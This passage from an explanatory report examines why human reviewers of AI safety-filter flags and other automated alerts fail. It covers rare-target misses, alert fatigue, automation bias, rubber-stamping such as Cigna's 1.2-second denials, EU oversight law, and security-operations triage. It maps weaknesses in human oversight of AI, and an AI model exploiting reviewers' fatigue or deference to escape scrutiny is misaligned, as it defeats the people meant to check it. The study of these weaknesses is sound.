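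Reviewers of AI conversations have more information than a red light gives, so they are unlikely to choose flags at random. They could still match the rate of harmful cases by coming to expect a certain number a day and adjusting their criterion until they find that many. If Filter B's reviewers, with a sensitivity of 2, upheld 85 flags a day because they knew that about 85 were harmful, only about 32 of the flags they upheld would be harmful. They would also uphold 53 harmless exchanges and miss 53 harmful ones. Neither experiment tested this, but a company that gives reviewers an expected rate of harmful cases, or a target for it, encourages them to work this way.

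### Missing what is rare

Reviewers can also miss harm when no alarm is involved, because they seldom see it. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner demonstrated this low-prevalence effect in 2005 with an artificial baggage-screening task. *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* reports that the share of targets people missed rose four-fold when the proportion of bags containing a target fell from 50% to 1%. Researchers have since found the same pattern when people look for a T among Ls, and trained radiologists and airport security officers are also susceptible. According to *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance*, untrained people can miss 40% or more of the targets when 10% or fewer of the images contain one.

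For a reviewer, the relevant prevalence is the proportion of harmful exchanges in the queue, which is the filter's precision. Harmful exchanges make up one in 100,000 of the illustrative service's traffic, but 1.7% of Filter B's queue. Filtering therefore reduces the low-prevalence effect somewhat, though a broader filter reduces it less. In Filter A's queue the proportion is 0.19%, which is lower than the cancer rate that *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* gives for women screened in North America, three or four per thousand.

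Particular kinds of harm are rarer still. *The ultra-rare-item effect* (2014) analysed an airport-screening game in which players looked for illegal items. Of the 78 kinds of item, 30 each appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted these only 27% of the time, according to the Association for Psychological Science's *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*. They spotted 92% of the items that appeared more than 1% of the time. If one in a hundred of the harmful exchanges in Filter B's queue concerned biological weapons, a reviewer would meet one in about 6,000 cases, or 0.017%. A team might therefore catch most harmful exchanges but still miss many of the kind its company fears most.

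Psychologists disagree about why people miss rare targets. People may stop searching sooner or want more evidence before reporting a target, and sometimes they press "absent" too quickly out of habit. Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) offer a simpler explanation in *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*. They had people search 1,420 displays for a coloured T among Ls. The T appeared in 10% of the displays for 27 people and in 50% for the other 33. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked participants whether they had been thinking about the search or something else. Participants missed more targets when their minds had wandered, and in most of the analyses this accounted for most of the increase in misses when targets were rare. Participants whose minds had wandered also took longer to say that a target was absent, so managers cannot assume that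 slow reviewers are being careful.

Feedback may also influence how rarity affects errors. Cox (2026), in *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change*, compared searches in which 80% and 20% of displays held a target. When 106 people were told after each display whether they were right, they missed a larger share of targets when targets were rare, as usual. When another 98 people got no feedback, rarity had no reliable effect on misses, but they more often reported targets that weren't there. Cox suggests that without feedback, people suspect they are missing something and become more willing to report a target.

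Most safety reviewers get little feedback on the cases they dismiss. On Cox's account, they might start to see harm in innocent conversations, and users would suffer for it. But Dewis and colleagues gave no feedback either, and their participants missed more targets when targets were rare. Targets were rarer in their study (10%) than in Cox's (20%), and harmful conversations are rarer still in filter queues, so missed harm seems the greater worry.

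The effect has proved hard to remove. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, list methods that failed: showing people which parts of the image they hadn't looked at, filming them, splitting the image in two, and making them wait before answering. Having two people search gave mixed results. Making targets less rare is one approach that has worked. Becker and colleagues gave 102 students 250 displays, of which 10% held a T, and added 50 displays followed by feedback. The students found more of the targets in the original 250, whether the added displays came in one block or were scattered among the rest. They also spent longer on displays without a target, an average of 2.99 seconds instead of 2.76, and false alarms did not rise.

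In a further experiment with two kinds of target, the extra displays helped mainly with the kind that appeared in them more often. Practice at spotting one kind of harm may therefore do little to help reviewers spot another. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* also notes that the extra targets increased false alarms in earlier work, which for a safety team would mean more wrongly banned users.

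All these experiments used pictures. A reviewer reading a conversation has to understand what someone meant, which is a different skill from finding a T in an image. Stopping early and mind wandering probably affect readers too, especially in long conversations with one harmful passage, but these experiments don't show that the four-fold figure applies to text.

### Attention over a long watch

Vigilance is the ability to keep watching for something that seldom happens. In the classic test, from the 1940s, Norman Mackworth had people watch a clock hand that moved in small regular jumps and report the occasional double jump. They missed noticeably more double jumps after the first half-hour of a two-hour session.

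A double jump in the clock test is over in a moment, so anyone who looks away misses it. *Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* points out that screening is different because the image stays in front of the expert until the expert moves on. A flagged conversation in a queue also stays in place, so a reviewer whose attention lapses can read it again if the schedule allows. The clock test applies better to people who watch an AI agent work in real time, because a harmful command may scroll past in a second among hundreds of ordinary ones.

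People's responses can also change with time on the job for reasons other than fatigue. In the chemical plant study, the differences between the groups grew from the first 13-minute block to the second, probably because the students were learning how much to trust their alarms. A rest break would restore their attention but would not change what they had learned.

### Doctors and drug alerts

Medical software warns doctors about allergies and dangerous drug combinations, and doctors override most of the warnings. *Effects of workload, work complexity, and repeated alerts on alert fatigue* (Ancker, Edwards and colleagues, 2017) cites a 2006 review that found override rates of 49% to 96%. The usual explanation is alert fatigue, a decline in attention and response after many alerts, most of them false. Yet the same review found no relationship across studies between the number of alerts and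 the percentage that doctors overrode.

Ancker and colleagues considered two possible explanations for alert fatigue. One is overload, in which people have too much information to sort the useful alerts from the useless. The other is desensitisation, in which people respond less to an alert as they get used to it. The researchers examined nearly 1.6 million alerts received over three and a half years by 112 doctors and nurse practitioners at a network of health centres in and around New York. About 1.3 million were reminders about recommended care, such as vaccinations, and the rest were drug alerts. A typical clinician accepted 19% of the reminders and almost none of the drug alerts.

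For each additional reminder per visit, clinicians were 30% less likely to accept any given one, while the number of patients they saw in a year made no difference to the acceptance rate. Acceptance also fell by 10% for every five-percentage-point rise in the share of reminders that the clinician had already seen for the same patient that year. About a quarter of all reminders were such repeats.

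Taken at face value, the 30% drop is large enough to cancel the benefit of the extra reminder. A clinician who gets three reminders per visit and accepts 20% of them acts on 0.6 per visit. With a fourth reminder and an acceptance rate of 14%, the clinician acts on 0.56. But the figures come from comparing different clinicians, and those with more reminders may have differed in other ways. Clinicians who got more drug alerts also accepted more reminders, which is hard to explain by simple overload. Ancker and colleagues suspect this is because of patients who take many drugs.

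To test for desensitisation, Ancker and colleagues tracked six reminders from the month each was introduced. If people tire of an alert just from seeing it repeatedly, acceptance should start high and then fall. This happened with only one reminder, for flu vaccination, and the fall may have occurred because patients are more likely to have been vaccinated elsewhere by late in the season. The sample is small, however, and another study they cite found that doctors' response rate to alerts about recruiting patients for a clinical trial fell from about 50% to about 35% over 36 weeks.

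Workload may still matter. The records counted visits per year and contained nothing about time pressure or interruptions, so a part-time doctor with rushed appointments counted as having little work. Some of the overrides may also have been correct, because doctors often know something about the patient that the software doesn't. Nobody checked which overrides were wrong.

Studies of hospital wards show a similar pattern, though less precisely. *Wearable Electronic Monitoring of Vital Signs in Hospitalised Adults* reviews 48 studies of alerts from patient monitors and classifies the effects as mainly negative in 30, positive in 14 and mixed in 4. Some nurses ignored alarms or switched them off. Self-reported fatigue can be a misleading measure, however. In the interviews with hospital staff in *Experiences of Alert Fatigue and Its Contributing Factors in Hospitals*, some clinicians reported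 less fatigue from useless alerts because they had stopped relying on them.

### Settings where the effect is weak or absent

*False alerts in air traffic control conflict alerting system* (Wickens, Rice and colleagues, 2009) found no evidence that air traffic controllers who received more false alerts ignored more true ones, although investigators have partly blamed this "cry-wolf effect" for some collisions. The study examined radar data around 495 software alerts warning that two aircraft were on course to pass too close together, of which 45% were false. Controllers at centres with more false alerts left more alerts unanswered overall, but they responded no more slowly. Often they had already changed an aircraft's course before the alert sounded.

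This is good evidence that experienced people can tolerate many false alarms, but only at a precision of about 55%, which just meets Axelsson's target of one real alarm in two. Other systems have lower precision. In *Nuisance alerts in operational ATC environments*, Friedman-Berg, Allendoerfer and Pai (2008) estimated that 62% of alerts of the same type were a nuisance, as were 91% of warnings about low-flying aircraft. *The impacts of systematic false alarms on air traffic controllers' situation awareness* (2024) reports that 313 of 315 conflict alerts in one West African system over 11 months were false. That is a precision of one in 158, which is between those of Filter A and Filter B. We can't tell from Wickens and colleagues' data how controllers would behave at that level.

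Research on tornado warnings gives another negative result. In *Cry Wolf Effect?*, Lim, Liu and Egnoto (2019) found that the proportion of a county's warnings that were false did not predict whether residents of the southeastern United States took shelter. But the residents' estimates of that proportion were unrelated to the real figure, and they thought the warnings were more accurate than they were. False alarms can hardly erode trust if people don't notice them, but reviewers notice every one because their job is to identify them.

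The controllers' main advantage was probably that they could see the aircraft on radar and judge the danger for themselves. Manzey and colleagues tested this by repeating their experiment with 80 students who could now take about eight seconds to open a second screen and see for certain whether a container was bad. The cry-wolf effect almost disappeared. Even when only 10% or 30% of alarms were real, just two of 32 students ignored more than half of them, and the 10% group made the right decision on 98% of alarms. But the students did less work on the other task. Those in the three groups with the least precise alarms filled about 61 supply orders on average, compared with 75 when checking wasn't possible.

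Making the check slower had little effect. When it took 14 seconds, 60 new students checked slightly less often overall, but only three ignored more than 80% of alarms. Giving another 60 students a third task to do at the same time had a stronger effect. Those whose alarms had 10% precision ignored most of them, and three of these 12 students ignored more than 90%. At 30% precision, checking was still the most common response.

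If a reviewer needs three minutes to read a conversation, the check takes about 13 times as long as the slowest one in these experiments, and the reviewer is often still unsure afterwards. The lowest precision the experiments tested was also higher, at 10%, while only 1.7% of Filter B's flags are correct. The experiments give good reason to think that evidence and spare time protect people's judgement, but they don't show how much of either a safety team needs.

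Training helps less than one might hope. Radiologists and security officers still miss rare targets, although they are professionals, like the controllers and unlike most participants in the laboratory studies. In the New York clinics, nurse practitioners were more than four times as likely as physicians to accept a drug alert, even after Ancker and colleagues adjusted for differences between their patients. One possible reason is that the nurse practitioners had studied less pharmacology. Expertise may make people more willing to overrule an alert, which helps only if the alert is wrong.

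Understanding why an alarm was false probably matters too, though the evidence is indirect. When clinicians in New York had overridden a drug alert for a patient, the chance that they would override its repeats was 99.9%, compared with 58% when they had accepted the first alert. Someone who knows why an alert doesn't apply to a patient can dismiss it without distrusting other alerts, although continuing to dismiss it becomes risky if the patient's condition changes. An unexplained false alarm gives people reason to doubt the whole system. After repeated false alarms from the emergency siren in the town of Carnation, a resident told Nautilus that she would now wait to find out whether an alarm was real, and that waiting was "probably not the right decision".

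By these standards, trained reviewers are fairly well placed if they have access to the whole conversation and time to read it. Users whose phones show that an agent has paused, without a detailed explanation, are closer to the students who could not look inside the container. So are investigators who receive reports with too little detail to trace.

Extra work can also push people towards accepting alarms. In the busiest version of the chemical plant, students whose alarms were 70% precise stopped checking most of them and obeyed. Students whose alarms were 10% precise also stopped checking, but mostly ignored them. Both groups went by how reliable they expected the alarms to be, so busy reviewers may accept false flags from a filter with a good reputation as easily as they dismiss true flags from one with a poor reputation.

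## When reviewers defer to the machine's verdict

A reviewer who trusts the filter may uphold a false flag because the machine raised it, and an innocent user then loses an account or the police receive a worthless report. After many false alarms, reviewers can also make the opposite mistake and dismiss a true flag, so the harm goes ahead.

The more precise a filter is, the more tempting it is to uphold its flags without reading them. Few people would uphold everything in Filter B's queue, where 59 flags in 60 are false. But suppose another filter raises 100 flags a day and 90 are correct. A reviewer who upholds them all unread is right 90% of the time but penalises ten innocent users a day, or 3,650 a year.

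Deference can also let harm through. Suppose a company adds an AI model that reads each flagged conversation and recommends a decision. A reviewer who always follows the recommendation will dismiss every harmful case that the model wrongly recommends dismissing, so the company pays for a review that doesn't improve on the model's decisions.

### Bias, complacency and rubber-stamping

Suppose a filter flags a conversation in which a pharmacy student asks what dose of a heart drug is lethal. The earlier messages are plainly exam revision, but the reviewer upholds the flag and the student loses their account. This could happen in at least three ways.

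In automation bias, people accept a machine's verdict in place of their own check. The reviewer reads the revision questions but decides that the filter must have detected something. In automation complacency, people check a machine less than its error rate warrants because it usually works. The reviewer glances at the highlighted question and never scrolls up. Rubber-stamping is formal approval without a review that could have changed the outcome. Even a reviewer who doesn't trust the filter may select fifty flags and uphold them together because the daily quota leaves no time to read them.

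The biased reviewer and the rubber-stamping reviewer both ban the student, but the remedies differ. Better training might help the biased reviewer, whereas the rubber-stamping reviewer needs more time, more information or the authority to disagree. A reviewer who closes fifty flags unread as false alarms is also rubber-stamping if the company then counts them as reviewed.

In their 2010 review, *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation*, Parasuraman and Manzey concluded that automation complacency and automation bias overlap and that both depend heavily on where people direct their attention. Complacency appears when other tasks compete for that attention. Both problems affect experts as well as novices, and neither practice nor instructions reliably remove them.

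People can also follow a wrong recommendation after looking at the evidence against it. Some discount the evidence, and others look at it without taking it in. So a log showing that a reviewer opened the whole conversation doesn't prove that they considered it.

### The flight simulator experiments

In the classic experiment on automation bias, published by Skitka, Mosier and Burdick in 1999, 80 student volunteers used a basic flight simulator, half of them with an automated aid (Aviation Today, 2000). Skitka gives the details of what appears to be the same experiment in *Automation*, a report to NASA.

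The students used a joystick to keep a moving target centred while they watched four gauges and a map. They also had to press a button in response to 100 events over eight short flights. The aid announced most events and said what to do, but it failed to announce six and gave a wrong instruction for another six. The students knew that the aid could be wrong and that the gauges and map were always right.

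When the machine was wrong, students could make two kinds of error. An error of omission is failing to respond to a problem because the machine didn't report it. An error of commission is following the machine's wrong instruction without checking it, or despite evidence against it.

| | With the aid | Without the aid |
|---|---|---|
| Errors of omission, out of 6 | 2.44 (41%) | 0.18 (3%) |
| Errors of commission, out of 6 | 3.92 (65%) | not applicable |
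| Correct responses, out of 100 | 88.7 | 83.7 |

Nearly a quarter of the students with the aid followed all six wrong instructions, and only one student followed none. Yet the aid improved performance overall, because it was right far more often than it was wrong. A company that looked only at total accuracy would overlook the errors the aid caused.

The students underestimated the aid, guessing that about 82% of its instructions were correct when the true figure was 94%. Those who felt that it had taken over responsibility for the gauges and map followed more wrong instructions (a correlation of 0.66), but they reported this feeling after the flights, so it may have been partly an excuse.

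For a safety reviewer, upholding a false flag is an error of commission. An error of omission might be judging only the passage the filter highlighted and missing a worse one further down. The 65% figure doesn't transfer directly to reviewers. The students had to steer with a joystick at the same time, which reviewers don't, but they could also check an instruction by glancing at a gauge that was always right, and reviewers have no such gauge.

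### Recent studies of people checking AI

Doctors made similar mistakes with a chatbot in *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians*, a 2025 trial by Qazi and colleagues. Forty-four doctors in Pakistan had 75 minutes to diagnose six written cases and could consult advice from ChatGPT-4o. The researchers planted errors in the advice given to half of the doctors on three of the cases. That group averaged 73.3%, compared with 84.9% for the doctors with unaltered advice.

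All the doctors had taken 20 hours of AI training, including how to evaluate AI answers critically. They also had more than twelve minutes per case, so a severe shortage of time can't explain the result. But the trial had no group without AI advice, so it doesn't show whether the doctors would have done better without it.

A much larger experiment suggests that people defer more to AI when disagreeing takes more work. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check an AI system's suggestions in an annotation task. Requiring some participants to correct any errors they flagged made them less engaged and more likely to accept wrong suggestions. People who were sceptical of AI caught errors more reliably than those who favoured it.

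Many review tools probably build in the same problem. If upholding a flag takes one click and overturning it requires a written justification, a busy reviewer has a reason to uphold it. Requiring a justification only for upholding flags would encourage careless dismissals. A company that wants unbiased decisions should make both options take the same effort.

### Pressure, accountability and failed remedies

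The busiest students in Manzey's chemical plant study followed most of the fairly reliable alarms without checking them, and time pressure should have a similar effect on safety reviewers. A reviewer with 79 seconds for a conversation that takes three minutes to read can't read all of it, and the easiest substitute is to rely on the filter's verdict.

Accountability helps only under some conditions. Mosier, Skitka and Heers tested professional pilots in a simulator and found that telling them they would be held accountable did not significantly change their performance. Pilots who said they felt accountable were more likely to double-check the automation and made fewer errors, but they may simply have been more conscientious. Some pilots also remembered seeing cues that had never appeared, so asking reviewers is a poor way to find out whether they checked the evidence.

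Automation bias also seems to depend on what people are held accountable for. In a 2000 follow-up with students, Skitka, Mosier and Burdick reduced it by holding participants accountable for their accuracy or their overall performance. Managers who count only closed cases hold reviewers accountable for speed instead.

Skitka's NASA report also describes a test of several more obvious remedies on 144 students, who flew the simulator alone or in pairs. Some were told they *could* verify the aid's information, and others that they *must*. A third group learned about errors of omission and commission and how to avoid them. Half the crews also saw the word "Verify" beside every instruction.

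The order to verify, the on-screen prompt and the second person made no significant difference to either kind of error. Students taught about the errors still followed an average of 2.59 of six wrong instructions (43%), but this was fewer than the 3.84 in the group with ordinary training. The teaching did not reduce errors of omission.

Both people in each pair watched the same screen, but only one pressed the buttons, and the other had a sheet of multiplication problems to do. Two safety reviewers who each judge a case without seeing the other's answer might do better.

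People reduce their reliance on a machine after seeing it fail more than they increase it after seeing it succeed. Companies therefore have a reason to let reviewers see the filter's mistakes, although reviewers who see too many may start to ignore its flags.

### Cigna's 1.2-second reviews

In 2023 ProPublica and The Capitol Forum described how doctors at Cigna, one of the largest US health insurers, were approving a computer's decisions in bulk. Many states require a doctor to review a claim before an insurer rejects it on medical grounds. Cigna's PxDx system checked whether the patient's diagnosis was on a list of those that justified the test or treatment. If it wasn't, the claim went to a medical director for denial.

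Internal records showed that Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way over two months in 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each. One doctor, Cheryl Dopke, denied 121,000. "We literally click and submit," a former Cigna doctor said, adding that a batch of 50 took ten seconds.

At 1.2 seconds each, 300,000 decisions take 100 hours. At three minutes each, they would take 15,000 hours, or about 60 reviewers working full-time for the two months. Alan Muney, the former Cigna executive whose team created PxDx, told ProPublica that reviewing each rejection manually would be inefficient and require hiring many more medical directors. He said no doctor or nurse reviewed PxDx denials.

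One of Dopke's denials was for a $350 vitamin D test that had confirmed a deficiency in Nick van Terheyden, a doctor. On appeal, a second Cigna doctor upheld the denial because the records showed no earlier deficiency. Seven months after the test, an independent reviewer read the medical record and found that the test had been necessary. Cigna estimated in one document that only 5% of patients would appeal.

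Cigna called the reporting "biased and incomplete". In a longer defence, Cigna (2023) said that PxDx speeds up payments to doctors, and that Cigna automatically pays 94% of the claims it handles through the process, which covers only about 50 low-cost tests and procedures. According to Cigna, a denial doesn't deprive patients of care because they have already had their treatment, and most pay nothing extra. Their doctors can appeal or resubmit the claim with another diagnosis code. Cigna also says that the software only matches codes and uses no AI, and that medical directors review the claims that don't match.

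Much of this defence concerns how much harm the denials did, and it may well be right that most were minor, but that doesn't address the charge of rubber-stamping. Cigna says medical directors review the mismatches, which contradicts Muney's account, and it doesn't say how long they spend. If doctors made these decisions in about a second without a patient file, they had no evidence that could have led them to disagree, and training them about automation bias would not have helped.

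Patients have sued Cigna over the process. Bloomberg Government's *Cigna Automated Claims Denial Lawsuit Gets Court’s Go-Ahead* (2025) reports that a federal judge in California let part of one case proceed but dismissed the claims for denied benefits, with permission to amend them. Discovery was still under way in August 2026, when the two sides filed a *Joint Stipulation and [Proposed] Order to Extend Deadlines* (2026). They proposed a schedule in which arguments over whether the case can proceed as a class action would run until March 2027.

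### What European law requires of a reviewer

Article 14 of the EU's AI Act requires providers to design high-risk AI systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand a system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able "to remain aware" of what the article calls automation bias (European Commission, *Article 14*).

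These duties do not apply yet. They were due to take effect on August 2, 2026, but an amending regulation that came into force six days earlier delayed them. National Law Review reports that the new date is December 2, 2027 for systems used in areas such as employment, credit and law enforcement. For AI built into regulated products such as medical devices, the date is August 2, 2028, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025). Most safety filters on chatbots and coding agents probably fall outside these categories, so Article 14 serves more as a model for them than as a legal requirement.

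Article 14 of the AI Act has an obvious weakness as a model. Laux and Ruschemeier (2025), in *Automation Bias in the AI Act*, point out that the duty to make overseers aware of automation bias falls on the provider that builds a system, while the bias arises at the deployer, the organisation that uses it. The deployer controls workload and working conditions. It must assign competent people to oversight, but Article 14 doesn't require it to make them aware of automation bias. Providers may therefore treat a warning in the instructions as enough to meet their duty.

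Teaching students about automation bias cut their errors of commission by a third but left errors of omission unchanged, and even the "Verify" prompt on every instruction had no effect. Laux and Ruschemeier argue that courts and regulators should read Article 14 as requiring measures that actually reduce the bias. They also warn that providers could overcorrect and make reviewers too ready to reject correct output, and that the bias is hard to prove when nobody knows the right answer to a case.

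Article 14 is stricter for facial recognition and other remote biometric identification. At least two competent people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it, with some exceptions for police and border authorities. Separate checks matter because a second person helped little when reviewers shared a screen.

The EU's data protection law, the GDPR, already applies and deals with rubber-stamping more directly. Article 22 gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law or based on explicit consent. A company can stay outside Article 22 by involving a person in the decision, but only if the involvement is meaningful. Guidelines that EU data protection authorities adopted in 2018 say that the review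 must be more than a token gesture, and that the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision and must consider all the relevant data.

In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal applied this test to Uber, which had removed drivers for suspected fraud. Uber said its staff had reviewed the cases, but the court found their involvement little more than symbolic. Later that year, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA, the EU's Court of Justice ruled that producing a credit score can itself be an automated decision if a lender draws strongly on it. A safety filter's score could raise the same issue if reviewers almost always follow it. It is less clear when losing access to an AI service affects someone significantly enough for Article 22 to apply. A ban that cuts off a person's livelihood is a much stronger case than a single refused answer.

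Neither law limits how many cases a reviewer handles or sets a minimum time for each. A company could give its reviewers full authority and every relevant record and still leave them 79 seconds to decide each case.

### Does requiring human review make things worse?

*The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2021), by the public policy scholar Ben Green, surveys 40 such policies. It finds that they assume, without testing, that people can provide the oversight required, although the evidence suggests they cannot. Green argues that the policies therefore legitimise flawed algorithms, because an agency can adopt one, point to the human overseer as a safeguard and avoid responsibility when things go wrong.

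Green would put the burden on the institution instead. An agency would have to justify using an algorithm at all and provide evidence that its proposed form of oversight works. The public would have to review and approve that justification through a democratic process before the agency could go ahead.

The argument also applies to companies. "A person reviews every ban" sounds reassuring even if that person has no time to read, and it weakens the pressure to fix a poor filter. At Cigna, a doctor's signature made an automatic denial look like a medical judgement. Green made a similar point about Gmail account bans in the Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025), explaining that overseers "have many cases to review". Policymakers still favour requiring human review. Spatola (2026), in *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the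 Loop*, finds this requirement throughout current US proposals for AI in government.

The best argument for keeping human review is that people often fail at oversight because of how organisations set up the job. In Skitka's study, students without an aid noticed 97% of the events that students with one often missed. The independent reviewer who read van Terheyden's record reached the right answer after two Cigna doctors had not. Abolishing human review would also leave nobody to hear appeals against false flags. On this view, regulators should keep requiring human review but give a company credit for it only if the company can show that its reviewers catch the machine's mistakes.

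Green could accept much of this, since his own proposal requires evidence that oversight works. But he wants that evidence before an algorithm goes into use, and a filter's workload can change afterwards. Reviewers who pass a test when they have seven minutes per case may fail it a year later when they have 79 seconds, so a company would have to keep testing them for as long as the filter runs.

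## What security operations research shows about triage

Companies employed people to check automated warnings about cyberattacks long before anyone checked flags from AI safety filters. These people usually work in a security operations centre (SOC), a team that monitors an organisation's computers and networks for attacks and responds to them. Researchers have interviewed SOC staff, counted their alerts and tested their decisions, and this research is the best available evidence on people who do this kind of review for a living.

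### From alert to escalation

A SOC's detection tools raise an alert when activity on a network or computer matches a rule, such as a known piece of malware or a login from an unexpected country. Most SOCs feed these alerts into a central program called a SIEM (security information and event management system), along with logs from many other machines. The SIEM links related events and raises an alarm when the combination looks suspicious.

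A first-tier analyst then triages the alarm, which means deciding whether to investigate it further. The analyst checks which machine and which person were involved, often following a playbook for that kind of alarm. The first tier has less time per case than the other tiers. *Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019) describes the usual next step, in which cases too difficult for the first tier go to a second-tier analyst, who works out how far the attack has spread and may block the activity or deactivate an account. Large organisations may have a third tier, which looks for attacks that the tools missed.

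One tier can escalate a real attack to the next and still get no response. In 2013, a $1.6 million detection tool at the US retailer Target spotted malware attackers were using to steal customers' card data. Target's team in Bangalore escalated the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it, for reasons that remain unknown. The tool could have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's staff had switched that function off. Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) say in *99% False Positives* that SOCs commonly do this because they don't trust tools that raise so many false alarms to act alone.

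### False alarms and benign triggers

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 SOC practitioners and then interviewed 21 people in seven SOCs, five of them in Britain. In the survey, 14 of the 20 agreed that their tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed.

The 99% in the paper's title is one lead analyst's estimate of the share of the team's alarms that were false positives. The analyst added, "but we still have to look at them". The researchers asked interviewees what they meant by a false positive and found that the term covered both false alarms, where the tool reports a security event that didn't happen, and benign triggers, where the tool correctly reports an event that the organisation has a legitimate reason for. For example, one common rule detects outdated versions of Java, which attackers can exploit. The rule works perfectly, but it floods analysts with alarms from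 companies that know they run old Java and have decided to keep it. Alahmadi and colleagues concluded that most of the 99% were benign triggers, though this is also based on what staff told them.

A better detector can remove false alarms but not benign triggers, which are correct detections of harmless activity. To recognise these, analysts need to know something about the organisation. One team spent time investigating heavy traffic from a customer to another company, then learned that the customer had just bought that company. Another was puzzled when a client's network went quiet on a Friday, until the analysts remembered that the client had a different working week.

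Some cases are hard to classify. One customer sold a piece of furniture called a drop table, and "drop table" is also a database command that attackers use to destroy data. Every sale set off an alarm for a database attack. The analysts couldn't switch the rule off, because the same words might one day come from an attacker.

AI safety filters have benign triggers too. If a security consultant asks a chatbot for working attack code to test a client's network, a filter that flags the request has identified the content correctly, and only the client's permission makes it harmless. A classifier that recognises attack code more accurately will flag the consultant just as often. But if a filter flags a question about killing a frozen computer program as a threat of violence, better training should fix the error. A company that counts both kinds of flag as false positives can't tell how much retraining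 will help.

Alahmadi and colleagues list five properties of an alarm that analysts can act on:

- **Reliable:** the rule targets specific malicious behaviour, and its developers count false alarms separately from benign triggers.
- **Explainable:** the alarm gives its reason in terms the analyst can understand and check.
- **Analytical:** the system helps analysts ask and answer their own questions about a case.
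- **Contextual:** the alarm includes relevant facts about the organisation, such as its working hours.
- **Transferable:** the organisation can adapt the tool to its own network.

The list's recommendations come from the interviews, and the researchers didn't test whether alarms with these properties lead to better decisions. However, interviewees often complained about the lack of explanation. Many commercial tools give a one-sentence description and keep the detection logic secret, and one interviewee said he couldn't have much respect for an alarm that came without a reason.

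### What the alerts at one centre contained

In *True Attacks, Attack Attempts, or Benign Triggers?*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2024) counted alerts rather than relying on impressions. They obtained 115 million network alerts from 2018 to 2022 at the National Center for Supercomputing Applications in Illinois, which has more than 17,000 users and a nine-person security operations team. They also had the centre's forensic reports on 11 successful attacks from those years. With two of the centre's analysts, they examined each type of alert to work out what had caused it.

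| Cause of alert | Share of alerts |
|---|---|
| Benign trigger | 48.91% |
| Attack attempt that failed | 27.37% |
| Unknown | 23.72% |
| True attack | 0.01% |

These shares seem to describe only the 14 million alerts from December 2020 onwards. The researchers counted 7.06 million benign triggers, which is 49% of 14 million but only 6% of all 115 million. More than a third of the benign triggers came from penetration tests, in which outside testers attack a network to find its weaknesses.

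The precision of these alerts depends on what counts as harmful. At least 27% of them were correct if failed attacks count, but only about one in 10,000 was if the attack has to succeed. AI companies have to make the same choice about a user who asks for help with a weapon and is refused, and a published precision figure means little unless the company says whether it counts such cases. The table also has no row for false alarms. Any that occurred are presumably among the unknowns, so these data don't show how often the detection rules were wrong.

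Counting alerts can also give a misleading picture of attacks. Yang and colleagues linked 1,154 alerts to five of the true attacks, but 1,101 came from a single incident, in which an intruder took over a database server and used it to scan other machines. Someone who mined cryptocurrency on the centre's computers set off only one of the 24,921 alerts. Four of the 11 attacks set off no network alerts, so a reviewer who judged every alert correctly would still have missed them.

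In the later period the centre received about 25,000 alerts a day, and a router automatically blocked the source of 45% of them. If all nine staff had worked every day and shared the rest, each would have had about 1,500 alerts a day to judge. They also spent much of their time investigating attacks. An investigation took 53 days on average after the attack was discovered, and in 65% of the reports that recorded who was involved, it took more than one analyst. The centre tended to discover attacks during working hours, although attackers do not keep to those hours.

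Yang and colleagues warn that one research centre can't represent all SOCs. Part of its network is open to scientists around the world, which makes hostile connections harder to identify than they would be behind a company firewall. Companies with fewer outside users may well see a different mix of alerts.

### What managers and analysts disagree about

Kokulu and colleagues interviewed eight analysts and ten managers from SOCs in six industries. The table gives the share of each group that reported a problem, counting only those who answered the question.

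| Problem | Analysts | Managers |
|---|---|---|
| Too little automation | 33% | 78% |
| Poor measures of performance | 50% | 10% |
| Slow response | 20% | 50% |
| Tools that malfunction | 38% | 67% |
| High false positive rate | 13% | 20% |

With groups this small, one person can move a figure by ten points or more, but the gap on performance measures still deserves attention. Managers mostly relied on counts and times, such as the number of incidents or the average time to close one. One analyst complained that the number of events was useless because it included false positives, and suspected that managers liked it because it made the SOC seem to be improving. A safety team that reports how many flags it has reviewed has the same problem, since that number rises when the filter produces more false positives.

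Managers also wanted more automation, mainly for speed. Analysts were divided. One was glad that a morning task that used to take an hour or more now took a few minutes, while another thought managers cared more about automation than about the quality of the work.

The most surprising result is that 15 of the 18 participants did not consider false positives a major problem, which seems to contradict Alahmadi and colleagues. Analysts complained even less than managers, so the result doesn't seem to come from managers playing down a burden on their staff. It may be partly that staff don't blame the tool for alarms they call benign triggers. Tuning, the routine adjustment of rules to stop unwanted alarms, may also contribute, since all the participants did it. One manager offered to eliminate every false positive, "but I am going to miss some of the true positives".

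Several people told Alahmadi and colleagues that analysts at outsourced SOCs, which monitor the networks of paying clients, report anything suspicious to the client because they fear fines or looking incompetent. The client then has to sort out the alarms. Amazon's unchecked reports of child abuse material similarly shifted work onto investigators.

### Right decisions with poor explanations

Interviews can't show whether analysts make good decisions. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) tested 12 full-time analysts at a SOC in the German-speaking region of Europe. Each analyst had 30 minutes to judge six cases from the SOC's records using their normal tools, and had to write down why each alarm was true or false. Three reviewers then judged whether the explanations identified the real cause.

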